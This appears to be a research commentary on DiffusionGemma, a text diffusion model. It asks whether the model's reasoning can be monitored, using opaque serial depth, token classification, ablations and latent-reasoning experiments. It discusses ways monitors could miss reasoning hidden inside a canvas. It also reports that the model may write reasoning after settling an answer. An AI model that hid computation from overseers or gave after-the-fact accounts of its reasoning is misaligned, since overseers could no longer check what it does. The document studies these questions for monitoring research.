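Engels and colleagues wanted a readable channel because developers monitor language models partly by reading the reasoning they write before an answer. That works only for reasoning that passes through text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much computation a model can do without it being visible. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a state people can interpret. A model that runs four steps of ten operations each has a depth of 10 if people can interpret what passes between the steps and 40 if they can't.

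Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds for DiffusionGemma and for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the left-to-right model from which Google DeepMind built it:

| Model | Opaque serial depth, upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, channel readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, channel not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The longest chain ends after one step if the channel between denoising steps is readable, but runs through all 48 if it isn't. The depth of 28.6 is a worst case, since the model normally stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would make the depth about a third as large.

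The depth falls because the channel counts as readable, not because the model does less computation. The figure of 1.1 applies only to the restricted model. The released model still passes on the full matrix, and it may use the part that the restriction removes, even though the restricted model scores well without it.

Classifying a text diffusion model this way is also debatable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a definition under which some of these models count as having intermediate states in natural language. But it says their reasoning will probably be harder to follow than ordinary written reasoning, because a model that produces many tokens in parallel may learn to use them in less familiar ways. It also discusses a stricter rule that would give language diffusion models a high opaque serial depth.

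### What the retained tokens are

A matrix built from eight tokens is readable only if those tokens mean something to a reader. To check this, Engels and colleagues generated responses to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, using all 48 steps for each canvas. They sorted the retained tokens into these classes, taking the first that applied:

1. The token is the one that ends up at this position.
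2. It ends up within ten positions of this one.
3. It is similar to the final token here, meaning that it is among the 50 tokens with the closest embeddings.
4. It is similar to a final token nearby.
5. It is none of these, and counts as uninterpretable.

With the threshold of 0.03, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first four classes, even at the first steps. (One caption gives the threshold as 0.3, apparently a misprint.) The version with eight tokens left many unclassified, especially late in denoising. By then the network often assigns nearly all the probability to one token, and the other seven are fairly arbitrary. Engels and colleagues think these are probably noise but can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning, so the threshold version is the main evidence that the channel is readable.

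The classes are broad enough to include accidental matches. Ten positions on either side allow up to 21 final tokens, and with 50 similar tokens for each, over a thousand tokens could count as a match. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, but the retained tokens aren't a random sample of it, and commas and words like "the" appear within ten positions of almost any token. Comparing the retained tokens with the final text of a different response would give an estimate of the share of accidental matches, but Engels and colleagues report no such comparison.

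An unclassified token may still be readable. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, the researchers' summary of the study, suggests that some of these tokens may belong to another wording of the answer, or may be intermediate results that the model uses and then discards.

The restricted matrix also keeps the exact probability of every retained token, so the eight-token version passes on up to 2,048 probabilities per step. The model could in principle use them to carry information that can't be read from the tokens alone. Rounding the probabilities and repeating the tests would show whether their exact values matter.

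Monitoring the intermediate predictions would also be a lot of work, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. Eight tokens at each of 256 positions over 12 steps make 24,576 tokens for a single canvas.

Future models may not have equally readable channels. DiffusionGemma builds its matrix from token embeddings, which favours content that corresponds to tokens. A different architecture might lack this feature, and heavy reinforcement learning on final answers might teach a model to use the channel in less readable ways.

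### What full removal would add

The restriction shows that the retained tokens, together with the canvas, are enough to maintain the average scores on these tests. It doesn't show how much the performance depends on the matrix. If DiffusionGemma scored just as well without the matrix, any restriction that didn't itself harm performance would also maintain the scores, whichever tokens it kept. The study by Engels and colleagues doesn't report removing the whole matrix, in either the main text or the appendices.

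Zero would be an unusually fair replacement value for the self-conditioning matrix. The matrix is already zero at the first step of every canvas, because there is no earlier prediction to pass on. Gao points out that the small feed-forward network turns zeros into zeros, so a zero matrix has the same effect as skipping self-conditioning.

Google DeepMind's toolkit for fine-tuning the model also sets the matrix to zero for half of the training examples. This is common practice, and *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) traces self-conditioning to a 2023 paper that used the same proportion. If DiffusionGemma was originally trained this way, it has learned to work without the matrix at every noise level, whereas diffusion transformers are never trained with their massive activations set to zero.

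If the scores held up with the matrix fully removed, the canvas tokens alone would be enough for these tests, and it would matter much less whether people can read the matrix. A collapse in the scores would mean that the few retained tokens supply something the model needs. A partial drop would show how much of the matrix's contribution the restriction preserves.

Other text diffusion models show that the result could go either way. *LangFlow* (2026) compares self-conditioning on and off for MDLM, which works with discrete tokens, and for its own model, which works with continuous vectors. It measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, and generative perplexity, which is lower when the generated text is more predictable to another language model.

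| Model and measure | Without self-conditioning | With |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM, perplexity | 31.0 | 32.7 |
| MDLM, generative perplexity | 103.9 | 94.9 |
| LangFlow, perplexity | 49.0 | 30.0 |
| LangFlow, generative perplexity | 154.2 | 92.3 |

Self-conditioning helps LangFlow on both measures, but for MDLM it improves one and worsens the other. Other discrete models can depend on it much more. In *PreDiff-LM* (2026), removing self-conditioning raises perplexity from 69.0 to 214.0 when half of the tokens are masked. DiffusionGemma also works with discrete tokens, but it replaces them with random ones instead of masking them, so we can't predict from the MDLM or PreDiff-LM results how it would behave without self-conditioning.

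Self-conditioning can be tested on a finished model without retraining. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) multiplies the self-conditioning signal of a model called ELF-B by a factor between 0 and 1 during generation, and also tries switching the signal off partway through. The same tests on DiffusionGemma would show whether the matrix matters at all, and whether it matters more early or late in generation. As the title suggests, the signal can also cause repetition, so weakening it may have benefits as well as harms.

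### When less likely tokens matter

The average score can also stay the same even if some tasks need the discarded tokens. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* looked for such tasks and found two.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked DiffusionGemma for any letter from A to W, followed by the letter three places later in the alphabet. The model tends to answer "G, J". At an intermediate step, the researchers added some probability to H at the first position, but left G as the most likely letter. One step later, the model's prediction for the second letter switched from J to K, the letter three places after H.

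When the researchers added several letters at once, the corresponding answers all became more likely more often than chance would predict. They found no significant effect for tasks that involved multiplication or absolute values. These experiments show that the network can calculate with tokens that aren't its first choice. But the researchers inserted the values themselves, as in an edit to the middle of a U-Net, so the experiments don't show that the model does this on its own.

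In the second example, the model produced the candidate itself. When asked for a palindrome made of whole words, DiffusionGemma first predicted "All leaves fall when leaves fall all". During denoising, "All for one and one for all" gained probability and replaced it. When the researchers removed the second phrase's tokens from the distribution after a certain step, the second phrase no longer replaced the first.

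The model therefore needs the distribution to carry this phrase forward. But the removal continued for the rest of denoising, including the steps at which the phrase would have been the most likely option. Removing it only while it was second most likely would better test whether less likely tokens matter. Even so, as the follow-up points out, the channel is readable in both examples because it contains a mixture of ordinary letters or words.

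### Readable steps and an unknown algorithm

Engels and colleagues distinguish between variable transparency, which means people can understand the model's state at a given moment, and algorithmic transparency, which means they can work out how the model gets from these states to its output. Restricting the matrix provides evidence about variable transparency. They say DiffusionGemma still has less algorithmic transparency than a model that writes from left to right.

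The difficulty is that any part of a canvas can influence any other. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. At step 4 its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps the reasoning took shape, and the answer changed to 8. (The squares are those of 21 to 28. The answer 9 would be right if 400 counted too.)

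The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives a similar example, in which the models were asked to calculate $7\times(\sqrt{111+10}-3)-9^2$ and state the answer first. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and corrected itself at the end. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to the correct answer, −25, while the reasoning developed later in the canvas.

The sequence of states suggests that the model read its own reasoning and corrected the answer, but it could also arise if the network calculated the answer separately and needed several steps to finish. The order of events doesn't distinguish between these two algorithms. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) reports which positions the sampler accepted at each step, but this also shows only order, not which tokens depend on which.

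The finished text sometimes doesn't contain tokens that the model used to produce it. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever the last digit was 3. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3 first, worked out the following terms, and only then replaced the 3 with "Gold".

In separate tests, monitors that read only the written output could infer about as much about DiffusionGemma's reasoning as about Gemma 4's. But those outputs spanned many canvases, and only finished text passes from one canvas to the next. The tests could have missed reasoning hidden within a single canvas.

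The follow-up tested whether answers depend on the written reasoning by replacing part of that reasoning with random tokens. It held these tokens in place at every step and compared the answers with those from runs in which it held the model's own reasoning in place. The replacement changed answers to harder problems more often, and these answers also settled later in normal runs. Answers to easy problems often settled before the reasoning did, so the model may have written that reasoning afterwards to fit the answer.

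Replacing the text after an answer with random tokens can show that the answer depends on that text, but not how the model uses it. For the question about squares, one could remove one square from the list and hold the rest of the list fixed. If the model counts the list, its answer should fall from 8 to 7. If the answer stays at 8, the model probably isn't counting the list.
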